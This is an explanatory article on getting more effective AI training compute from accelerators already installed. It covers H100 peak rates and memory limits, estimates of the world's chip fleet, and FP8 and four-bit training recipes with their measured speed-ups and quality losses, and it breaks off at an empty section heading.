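# Getting more AI capability from accelerators already installed

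## What an installed fleet is and how its effective compute is counted

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work of training and using a model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, especially the H100, released in 2022. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. AI companies have raised their computing power mostly by buying more and better chips. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, that about 40% of the growth in training compute over the past decade came from larger numbers of chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs, which needed no new hardware.

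AI companies cannot always buy more chips. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China, under rules that have changed several times. Other companies run out of money or electricity. All of them can still get more from their installed fleet, meaning the accelerators already at work in data centres. They can train with numbers stored in fewer bits, which chips process faster. They can also waste fewer chip-hours, use models that activate only part of their network at a time, and keep old chips running instead of retiring them. The gains from these measures have to be added up carefully, because they can overlap and be counted twice.

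### What it costs to train a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Its parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts until the model predicts the next token well. The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second.

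Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs twice as much as the prediction did, because the program has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the values that pass between layers. That adds four operations, so:

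training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²³ operations. The rule leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of each document, so it underestimates the total for very long texts. Using a finished model, called inference, needs only the prediction step, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. A mixture-of-experts model holds many sub-networks and routes each token through only a few, so both rules count only its active parameters, the ones a single token uses.

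### The five factors

Dividing 9 × 10²³ by a chip's advertised speed gives a training time that nobody achieves. What a fleet delivers over a given period is a longer product:

effective compute = length of the period × chips in service × peak rate × MFU × share of hours on useful work × capability per operation

For a fleet of several chip types, one works out the product for each type and adds the results.

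The peak rate is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in a given number format, without skipping zeros. BF16 stores each number in sixteen bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but values less precise. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the rate at which chips perform the operations a model strictly needs, divided by the chips' peak rate. MFU falls when chips wait for data or for one another, and when they do extra arithmetic, such as recalculating a value to avoid storing it.

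The share of hours spent on useful work falls when chips sit idle between jobs or when training runs crash and lose their latest progress. Within a single run, engineers use the term goodput for the share of elapsed time spent on progress that is kept.

Capability per operation is how much a model improves per operation, relative to a stated baseline method. If a new design matches the baseline with half the operations, this factor is two.

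Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, each with a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. If MFU is 40% and 90% of hours are useful, the fleet performs about 9.2 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. That is enough to train the 10-billion-parameter model above, with less than a day to spare.

| Factor | What raises it in an existing fleet | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service | Retiring chips later | The chips that still work |
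| Peak rate | Shorter number formats | The shortest format the chip can calculate in |
| MFU | Better software, better networking | 100% |
| Share of hours on useful work | Fewer crashes, less idle time | 100% |
| Capability per operation | Sparse architectures and other better methods | No fixed limit |

The first four factors yield more operations per second, which can be checked by timing alone. The last yields more capability per operation, and its measured size depends on the baseline and capability test chosen. It is also the only factor without a fixed ceiling, and it has been rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that efficiency gains will soon let smaller and cheaper models match today's best.

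The factors affect one another, which causes most of the double counting. If a company moves its training from BF16 to FP8 and the run goes 1.4 times as fast, the peak rate has doubled, but MFU, now measured against the higher peak, has fallen from 40% to 28%. Anyone who multiplies the new peak by the old MFU will claim that the run is twice as fast. If the lower precision also makes the model slightly worse, capability per operation drops too. Similarly, mixture-of-experts models save operations but send more data between chips, which tends to lower MFU.

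### What an H100 can do

The chipmaker's figures need correcting before they go into the formula. An early NVIDIA (2024) datasheet listed 2,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 4,000 in FP8, with a footnote saying that the rates are half as high "without sparsity". NVIDIA later refined the numbers to 1,979 and 3,958, both marked with asterisks. Sparsity here is a hardware feature that skips zeros when they fall in a fixed pattern, which NVIDIA says doubles the standard rate. It is unrelated to mixture-of-experts models, which are also called sparse.

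Ordinary training does not produce zeros in that pattern, so the dense figures are the useful ones. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists them in his notes on the chip as 989.4 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,978.9 TFLOP/s in FP8. Rounded, 1,979 is both the BF16 rate with sparsity and the FP8 rate without it, and an MFU calculated against the wrong rate is off by a factor of two.

All this applies to the SXM version of the H100, the one in most large clusters. It has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and it draws up to 700 watts. The PCIe version is about a quarter slower and has a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. Hopper chips, including the H100, support FP8 but not FP4, while chips of the next generation, Blackwell, support both, according to the think tank Institute for Progress in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 has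 the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, with a capacity of 141 GB.

Peak rate and memory bandwidth together set a threshold:

989.4 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

If a calculation performs fewer than 295 operations on each byte it fetches, the arithmetic units have to wait for data, so memory limits the speed. Above 295, the arithmetic units limit the speed.

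A parameter in BF16 takes up two bytes and takes part in two operations for each token. A chip that handles one token at a time therefore performs one operation per byte, and can reach at most 1/295 of its peak. It has to handle about 295 tokens together, using each parameter for all of them once it has fetched it, before arithmetic becomes the limit. FP8 does not change this. The threshold doubles to about 591 operations per byte, but each parameter now takes up one byte instead of two, so the break-even point stays at about 295 tokens. (The sum counts only the traffic in parameters. Other data also has to move, which pushes the real figure up.)

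Training handles many thousands of tokens at a time and mostly sits above the line. Inference often sits far below it, because a model writes its answer one token after another. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters in FP8 just fits into one H100. For each token, reading all the parameters from memory takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators compensate by serving many users at once, as far as memory allows.

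IFP also says that processing power usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference. Shorter numbers can therefore speed up arithmetic if the chip has circuits for the format, and they reduce the number of bytes to be moved even if it doesn't. A Hopper chip, for example, can store parameters in four bits and calculate in eight, which captures much of the benefit of the shorter format when memory is the limit.

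### What counts as a purchase

"Without new purchases" is hard to apply exactly. A workable test is whether a change increases the number of accelerators in the fleet. New software doesn't, so it clearly meets the condition.

New networking for old chips also passes the test. Faster cables and switches raise MFU because chips spend less time waiting for one another, while the number of chips and their peak rate stay the same. IFP thinks it may even be possible to connect H200s in networks as large as those of Blackwell systems. The new equipment can be expensive, since networking accounts for 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Extra memory for an H100 fails the test because the memory sits inside the chip's package, so the only way to get an H200's 141 GB is to buy an H200.

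Renting makes a fleet harder to define. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a definition based on ownership would leave two of the world's largest users with almost no fleet. Chips under contract therefore have to count, which means that a new contract enlarges the renter's fleet just as a purchase would. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, and part of its successor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the price of the whole deal at up to 15 billion dollars a year. The deal expands Anthropic's fleet but adds no chips to the world's, so the world's effective compute rises only to the extent that the chips were idle before or that Anthropic gets more out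 of them than xAI did. Whether renting counts as a gain "without new purchases" therefore depends on whether the question is about a company or the world.

Chips that a company has paid for but not switched on are not yet installed, so turning them on counts as growth of the fleet, even though it requires no new purchase. Installation can be quick. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year said it took weeks.

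### The world's fleet

To compare different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak dense rate in eight-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on peak rate, a company that doubles its MFU has the same number of H100-equivalents as before. Keeping old chips in service doesn't change the totals either, because Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips.

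By the end of 2025 the large chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence, because many weaker chips offset the Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Not all of the chips sold were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take one quarter to get from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two.

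Adding up Epoch AI's estimates by chip type gives the composition below. The total is 18.1 million because data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete.

| Chips | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 6.4 | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 4.6 | 26% |
| Google TPU | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 6% |
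| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 4% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 2% |

The Amazon row is the least reliable and the Nvidia rows are the most reliable, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so the table probably understates Blackwell. The Hopper row includes about 1.5 million H20s, which are less powerful Hopper chips that Nvidia made for export to China. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

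Hopper made up about a quarter of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and its share has been falling fast. An older Epoch AI snapshot put Hopper at 77% of Nvidia's total computing power, while the table implies 41%. The Hopper chips are still installed, but many newer chips have been added. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, more than two-fifths of all the Hopper capacity in the table.

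A count of publicly documented clusters gives a very different picture. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 460,904 Hopper GPUs in operation on 1 July 2026 against about 120,000 Blackwells, and calls Hopper "the installed base". But the index covers only about a tenth of the Hoppers that Nvidia has sold, and an even smaller fraction of the Blackwells. Sales data are a better guide to the world's total because the index reflects the clusters whose owners discuss them publicly.

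Estimates of the fleet's growth depend on the years they cover. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the rush of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's latest estimate, published in October 2026. Similarly, a November 2026 finding put the growth of eight-bit computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. The newer, lower figures are better for planning. At that pace, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would have grown to roughly 50 million. Hopper's share would have fallen to about a tenth, unless H200 sales to China, which the US government decided to permit in December 2025, have added a great deal.

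Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over the same year in which eight-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Its index for agents also counts memory and the links between chips, which peak rates leave out. An old fleet therefore falls behind faster at running agents than it does when measured in H100-equivalents.

Growth figures can also be used to express an efficiency gain as time. If the world's fleet grows g times a year, a gain of F times is worth 12 × ln F ÷ ln g months of that growth. A doubling is worth seven months at 3.3 times a year and nine months at 2.5. But better use of existing chips raises effective compute once, while buying more chips raises it every year for as long as the buying continues. Suppose two companies start with equal fleets. One doubles its effective compute through better software and buys nothing, while the other keeps its methods and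 grows its fleet 2.5 times a year. After nine months they are level. After two years the buyer has three times as much effective compute as the other company, or six times as much if it has also adopted the better software.

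## Training in eight-bit numbers

Switching training from BF16 to FP8 on Hopper GPUs has produced results ranging from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of about 1.6 times, even though an H100's peak rate is twice as high in FP8. Some of the potential gain is lost to the extra work that keeps training accurate with so few bits. More is lost because training involves much besides multiplying matrices.

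### What eight bits can hold

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent, and the rest hold the mantissa, which is the fraction after the leading one:

value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2^exponent

For example, 0.3125 is 1.25 × 2⁻². More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values. The smallest values, called subnormals, have no leading one and are evenly spaced down to zero.

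FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, while E5M2 has five and two.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Worst rounding error, above the subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.4% |
| E5M2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 11% |
| E4M3 | 448 | 0.002 | 6% |

Between 64 and 128, E4M3 can represent only multiples of eight, so 101 rounds to 104. Many of these rounding errors cancel in a matrix multiplication, because each result is a sum of thousands of products. Values outside the format's range are a bigger problem.

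Training multiplies three kinds of numbers: the parameters, also called weights; the activations, which pass from layer to layer; and the gradients, which measure how a small change in a value would change the model's error. Gradients are often tiny, and E4M3 rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero, so some corrections to the weights are lost. A few activations, called outliers, are far larger than the rest, and any above 448 overflow in E4M3. Earlier recipes therefore used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2, which has a wider range but less precision, for the gradients in the backward pass.

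### Scaling factors

The remedy is to shrink or stretch the numbers before rounding them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the usual rule for a group of numbers X, where F is the largest value in the format:

scaling factor S = largest absolute value in X ÷ F

stored numbers = X ÷ S, rounded to FP8

restored numbers = S × stored numbers

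The largest number in the group lands at the top of the range, so nothing overflows, and small numbers move up with it. Treating a whole tensor (a full matrix of weights, activations or gradients) as one group with a single factor adds the least overhead, but one outlier then sets the scale for millions of other numbers.

Suppose the largest value in a tensor is an outlier of 1,000. In E4M3, a single factor for the whole tensor would be 1,000 ÷ 448, or about 2.2. Dividing by it shrinks a value of 0.002 to 0.0009, which rounds to zero. If each block of numbers has its own factor instead, and the largest value in the small number's block is 0.05, then 0.002 is recovered as 0.00201. The outlier affects the rounding of values only in its own block. Using one factor per row falls between these two choices.

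Small blocks slow down the multiplication. Each result is a sum of products, and with one factor per tensor the program can add up everything first and multiply by the factors once at the end. The same is true of one factor per row of the first matrix and one per column of the second. If the factors change partway along the sum, the program has to rescale each partial sum before adding it to the others:

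result = sum over blocks of (first factor × second factor × sum of the products in the block)

Blackwell chips do this rescaling in hardware. Older chips need extra software steps, as Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) explain in *LLMQ*, which describes a program for training models on consumer graphics cards. They also explain that, to set the scale, a program can either find the largest value in the current tensor, which takes an extra pass over the data, or reuse the maximum from earlier steps, which avoids that pass but clips values that suddenly grow.

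### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 that FP8 works at scale. Its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). By the six-operation rule, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. NVIDIA had offered software for FP8 training for some time, but no open-source large model had used it, according to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The company first tested the recipe on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters.

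The program splits activations into 1 × 128 strips, each holding 128 values from a single token, and gives each strip its own scaling factor, so extreme values in one token cannot distort the values of other tokens. For the weights it uses 128 × 128 blocks. It uses E4M3 for all these numbers in both the forward and backward passes. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of the stability of FP8 training, reports no known earlier work that did this. With such small groups, the scaling factors supply most of the range, so E5M2's extra exponent bit is no longer worth losing a bit of precision.

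The tensor cores of Hopper chips, the circuits that multiply matrices, keep only about 14 bits of the running sum when they work in FP8. Once the sum reaches 1,000, it can change only in steps of about 0.06, so adding a much smaller product has no effect. DeepSeek's program therefore interrupts the sum after every 128 products, copies the partial result to the chip's general-purpose circuits (the CUDA cores) and adds it to a 32-bit total. The scaling blocks are also 128 long, so the program applies their scaling factors at the same point.

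Some parts of the model stay in their original precision because they are sensitive to rounding. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors; the output head, which turns vectors back into token probabilities; the gating modules, which choose the experts; normalization; and attention, which combines information from different tokens. So "FP8 training" means that most of the large matrix multiplications run in FP8. The master copy of the parameters also stays in a longer format, because a typical update is much smaller than the gap between adjacent FP8 values and would be lost to rounding.

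DeepSeek compared the recipe with BF16 on two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The difference in loss, the error in predicting the next token, stayed under 0.25%, according to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025). *To FP8 and Back Again* argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix code if earlier methods had been stable and economical. It also calls for tests of whether new FP8 methods match BF16 in general or only on familiar architectures and settings. That request is fair, because a short run on a standard model is weak evidence of how the last trillion tokens of a long run will go.

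The recipe also takes extra time. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek says that moving partial sums between the two kinds of circuits adds a large overhead, and asks chipmakers to build the scaling into the tensor cores. That would be a hardware change, so a software update cannot add it to existing Hopper chips.

### Why doubling the peak rate does not double the speed

Suppose matrix multiplication takes a share f of the time of a training step, and FP8 makes it s times as fast. The rest of the step takes as long as before, so:

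speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If matrix multiplication takes up 60% of a training step (f = 60%) and eight-bit numbers make it twice as fast (s = 2), the whole step runs 1.43 times as fast. If it takes up 80%, the step runs 1.67 times as fast. The rest of the step includes attention, normalization, the parameter update and waiting for data from other chips. The whole step would run twice as fast only if matrix multiplication took up all of it.

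The conversion to FP8 takes time too. If it adds a share c of the original step, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s + c)

With f at 60%, a conversion cost of 10% lowers the gain from 1.43 to 1.25. A cost of 30% wipes it out.

Schultheis and Alistarh counted the operations for a model with 7 billion parameters. Per token, 39.2 billion operations run in FP8 and 3.9 billion remain in BF16, mostly in the output head. Even if the chip did nothing else and conversion took no time, the speed-up by these counts would be at most 83% (Schultheis and Alistarh give 90%).

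### What FP8 has delivered

The most relevant test for owners of H100s comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*. They trained a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions on 256 Hopper GPUs. Each GPU processed 1,122 tokens per second in BF16 and 1,157 in FP8 with a scaling factor for each block, a gain of 3%. For a model with 236 billion parameters, FP8 was 5 to 6% slower than BF16 under the same settings.

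Memory explains part of this. A training program stores activations for the backward pass, but discards some and recalculates them later if it runs out of room. In the larger model, FP8 used more memory than BF16 despite its smaller format (74% against 68%), and both ran out when the program tried to recompute less. Schultheis and Alistarh found the same effect on consumer cards, because FP8 needs extra room for converted and transposed copies of the matrices, and because a program that recomputes whole layers anyway has few stored activations left to shrink.

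With the smaller model and the least recomputation, only FP8 fitted into memory, and it reached 1,831 tokens per second, almost the same as BF16's best result of 1,839. Zhang and colleagues used these runs as baselines for a method that stores activations in four bits, and they may not have tuned the FP8 version as thoroughly as DeepSeek tuned its own. Still, they used NVIDIA's standard FP8 recipe, which most companies would try first.

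In *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), a paper on software for training robot-control models, Baidu's engineers moved 218 layers of the model π0.5 to FP8 on eight GPUs. The time for the affected matrix multiplications fell by 55%, from 428 to 191 milliseconds, but throughput rose by only 13%. At the reported speed, a step with 32 samples per GPU took about 1.32 seconds in BF16. Assuming that the profile covers one step, these multiplications made up roughly a third of that time. FP8 saved 237 milliseconds of matrix time, but the step became only about 156 milliseconds shorter because conversion and other overhead offset the other 81.

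Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, found much the same on AMD's MI300A. The largest FP8 multiplications ran twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while the least favourable sizes gained only 16%. A training step for a model with 1.48 billion parameters ran 1.15 times as fast, but it launched 1.65 times as many kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, because separate kernels did the conversion. The final loss was also up to 36% higher than with BF16. They had not tuned the recipe, so this shows what can happen when FP8 is used carelessly but is little evidence of how well it can work.

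Their tests of finished models show how much conversion to FP8 affects speed. In a simple program, FP8 made the multiplications 1.55 times as fast but slowed the whole layer to 0.86 times its former speed. A serving program that merged the conversion into the preceding kernel ran 1.13 to 1.44 times as fast with FP8 as without it.

The best documented gain in training is on consumer hardware. On a single RTX 4090, Schultheis and Alistarh measured a speed-up from eight-bit training of 20% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 42% at 1.5 billion, 51% at 3 billion and 59% at 7 billion. The gain rose because larger models have larger matrices, and the work of multiplying matrices grows faster than the work of converting them. At 14 billion parameters, however, the gain fell to 54%. On NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with slow memory, the gain was zero for the smallest model and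 41% for the one with 7 billion parameters.

These figures probably overstate what an H100 would gain. The RTX 4090 performs about 165 BF16 operations for each byte it can fetch from memory, against 295 for the H100. Matrix arithmetic therefore takes up more of the RTX 4090's time, so faster arithmetic helps it more.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of scaling on models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Training ran up to 1.5 times as fast as in BF16 with one scaling factor per tensor, and 10 to 20% faster than in BF16 with one per block.

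| Measurement | Scaling | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Schultheis and Alistarh, RTX 4090, 7 billion parameters | Tensor | +59% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8 to 32 billion | Tensor | Up to +50% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh, RTX 4090, 0.5 billion | Tensor | +20% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8 to 32 billion | Block | +10 to +20% |
| Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, MI300A, 1.48 billion | Tensor | +15% |
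| *LoongForge-Embodied*, π0.5 | Tensor | +13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 256 Hopper GPUs, 671 billion | Block | +3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Hopper GPUs, 236 billion | Block | −5 to −6% |

The careful scaling that made FP8 safe for DeepSeek-V3 also cancels much of FP8's speed advantage. It is sensible to expect a gain of 0 to 20% for a large mixture-of-experts model on Hopper chips. If the world's fleet of accelerators grows 2.5 times a year, a 15% gain is equivalent to a little under two months of that growth, and even a 50% gain is equivalent to only about five months.

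The gain shrinks further if FP8 makes the model worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and found that FP8 raised the loss by 0.29%. Even this small increase matters because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If it takes ten times the compute to lower the loss by 10%, then a 0.29% increase is equivalent to losing about 6% of the compute, which is more than the 3% that FP8 gained in speed on their largest model. The increase in loss may be partly chance, since it comes from a single comparison.

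### Reinforcement learning is less forgiving

Most of the evidence on quality concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. Chen and colleagues found that FP8 can greatly reduce quality at this stage. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and its average score on eight tests ended lower with FP8 than with BF16, by 11.5 points with scaling per tensor, 10.6 points with scaling per row and 3.5 points with scaling per block.

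They traced the fault to a safeguard in the training method. For each token, the program divides the new probability by the old one. To keep any single update from changing the model too much, it stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once this ratio drops to 0.8. FP8 makes small errors in both probabilities, and the division enlarges the error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. Many ratios then appear to have reached 0.8 when they have not, so the program stops penalising those tokens too early. Most of them come from garbled answers. After about 100 steps, garbled answers became more common and the scores fell.

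Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 stopped the garbling, but the model received too many penalties and became overcautious. Calibrated clipping, the repair that worked, recalculates the limits every 20 steps. The program runs the same batch through the model in BF16, measures what share of bad tokens the limit would stop there, and chooses an FP8 limit that stops the same share. It then adjusts the upper limit, which applies to good answers, to restore the balance between rewards and penalties.

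| Training format | 8 billion parameters, eight tests | 32 billion, eight tests | 14 billion, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 57.6 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| FP8 per tensor, before → after repair | 46.1 → 55.9 | 49.1 → 51.1 | 35.7 → 47.9 |
| FP8 per row, before → after repair | 47.0 → 56.5 | 49.0 → 51.7 | 38.1 → 46.5 |
| FP8 per block, before → after repair | 54.1 → 58.6 | 50.8 → 53.4 | 41.6 → 47.4 |

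With per-block scaling, the repair brought the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters level with BF16 or slightly above it. The 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained with a different algorithm and tested on a single mathematics competition, still scored 3.0 to 4.4 points below BF16. In that experiment, a run that trained in BF16 and used FP8 only to generate answers also lost 3.5 points, so the remaining loss probably comes from generation rather than training. A company considering FP8 for both would have to weigh such losses against faster training and roughly 30% faster generation.

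### Who can still gain

FP8 has spread quickly since DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek released its matrix code, and the methods are now part of standard software. According to Colfax Research, NVIDIA's CUTLASS library has supported the promotion of partial sums since version 3.2, does it by default on Hopper, and added per-block scaling in version 3.7. In March 2026 Zhang and colleagues called low precision "a standard technique" for training large models efficiently, and in September Chen and colleagues described FP8 as widely adopted in pretraining. Neither paper includes a count of users, and the leading American companies seldom publish their number formats. But a company with tens of thousands of Hopper chips and good engineers has most likely already made this one-time switch.

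Three groups can still gain: companies that train in BF16, those that use FP8 for pretraining but not yet for reinforcement learning, and those whose FP8 software loses most of the possible speed-up to format conversion. The last group will see the gain as higher MFU, because their MFU is already measured against the FP8 peak rate. Owners of A100s will gain nothing, because those chips have no FP8 circuits.

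H100-equivalents already use the eight-bit peak rate, so doubling a fleet's size in that unit to account for the move to FP8 counts the same gain twice.

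## Training in four-bit numbers, with and without hardware support

NVIDIA has trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in four-bit arithmetic, and its loss stayed close to that of BF16 training. Four-bit arithmetic is faster only on chips with circuits for it, such as Blackwell. H100s lack these circuits, but storing and sending numbers in four bits can still save memory and network traffic, which speeds up training under some conditions.

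### What four bits can hold

The four-bit format E2M1 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The worst rounding error above the subnormals is 20%, compared with 6% for E4M3. The largest value is only 12 times the smallest positive one, so every small group of numbers needs its own scaling factor. Blackwell chips support two schemes for these scaling factors, MXFP4 and NVFP4.

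| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scaling factor of each block | A power of two | An E4M3 number |
| Scaling factor of the whole tensor | None | One 32-bit number |
| Storage per number, with the block's factor | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

Suppose the largest value in a block is 3.4. Scaling it to the top of the range requires a factor of 3.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.567. MXFP4 has to round this up to the next power of two, which is 1. NVFP4 can use 0.5625, the nearest E4M3 value (leaving aside the factor for the whole tensor).

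| Original | Stored in MXFP4 | Restored | Stored in NVFP4 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.375 |
| −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −1.688 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.844 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

The errors add up to 0.9 in MXFP4 and less than 0.2 in NVFP4. MXFP4 does badly here because no number in the block is large enough to use the values 4 and 6. If the largest value were exactly 6, both formats would use a factor of 1 and give the same result.

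NVFP4's block factors are finer than powers of two but have a narrower range. The program therefore first rescales the whole tensor so that these factors fit into E4M3, which requires an extra pass through memory to find the tensor's largest value.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two four-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Compared with training in BF16, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

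### NVIDIA's recipe

NVFP4 is the better format, but when NVIDIA used it for every linear layer without other measures, training diverged early, meaning the loss rose and did not recover. NVIDIA's recipe adds four measures, each to address a different fault.

Some layers, especially the last ones, need more range and precision than four bits provide. In a model with 12 billion parameters, NVIDIA kept the first two and the last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, which make up 16% of the linear layers. This was cautious, since training also stayed stable with only the last four blocks in BF16. Attention, embeddings, the output head and normalization also stay in higher-precision formats, much as in FP8 recipes.

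Stochastic rounding removes the bias that ordinary rounding can introduce. If a thousand scaled gradients all equal 0.2, ordinary rounding turns each of them into 0, and their sum is 0 instead of 200. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, favouring the nearer one. It turns 0.2 into 0.5 40% of the time and into 0 60% of the time, so the average stays at 0.2. But it increases the error on individual numbers, and NVIDIA applies it only to gradients. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, stochastic rounding of weights or activations made training diverge.

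Two-dimensional scaling keeps the weights consistent between the forward and backward passes. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, swapping its rows and columns, but the chip only supports scaling blocks that run along the direction in which it adds up products. With strips of 16 numbers, a weight therefore shares a scaling factor with its row neighbours in one pass and its column neighbours in the other. It can then round to two different values, so training computes the gradient of a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single factor, which transposing doesn't change. It keeps the more accurate strips for activations and gradients, because training is less sensitive to a mismatch there.

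Outliers can still spoil a block of 16. A Hadamard transform spreads them out by adding and subtracting the numbers of a group in fixed patterns, and turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The transform is a kind of rotation, so if the program applies it to both matrices, it cancels out in the product:

(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

A Hadamard transform can also concentrate evenly spread values into one large value, turning (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). Flipping some signs at random beforehand makes this unlikely. For example, (4, −4, 4, 4) becomes (4, 4, −4, 4). NVIDIA uses these random Hadamard transforms only in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. In other multiplications, they made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, probably because they add rounding errors.

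Removing any one of the four measures partway through training raised the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model. Other recipes can do without some of them. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes on a 430-million-parameter model. NVIDIA's recipe raised the loss by 1.41% over BF16, while the rival recipe *Quartet II* (2026) raised it by 1.07%. Quartet II uses strips for the weights as well, and chooses the better of two candidate factors for each block. The comparison changed both features together, so the advantage may come entirely from the choice of factors.

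### How the large runs went

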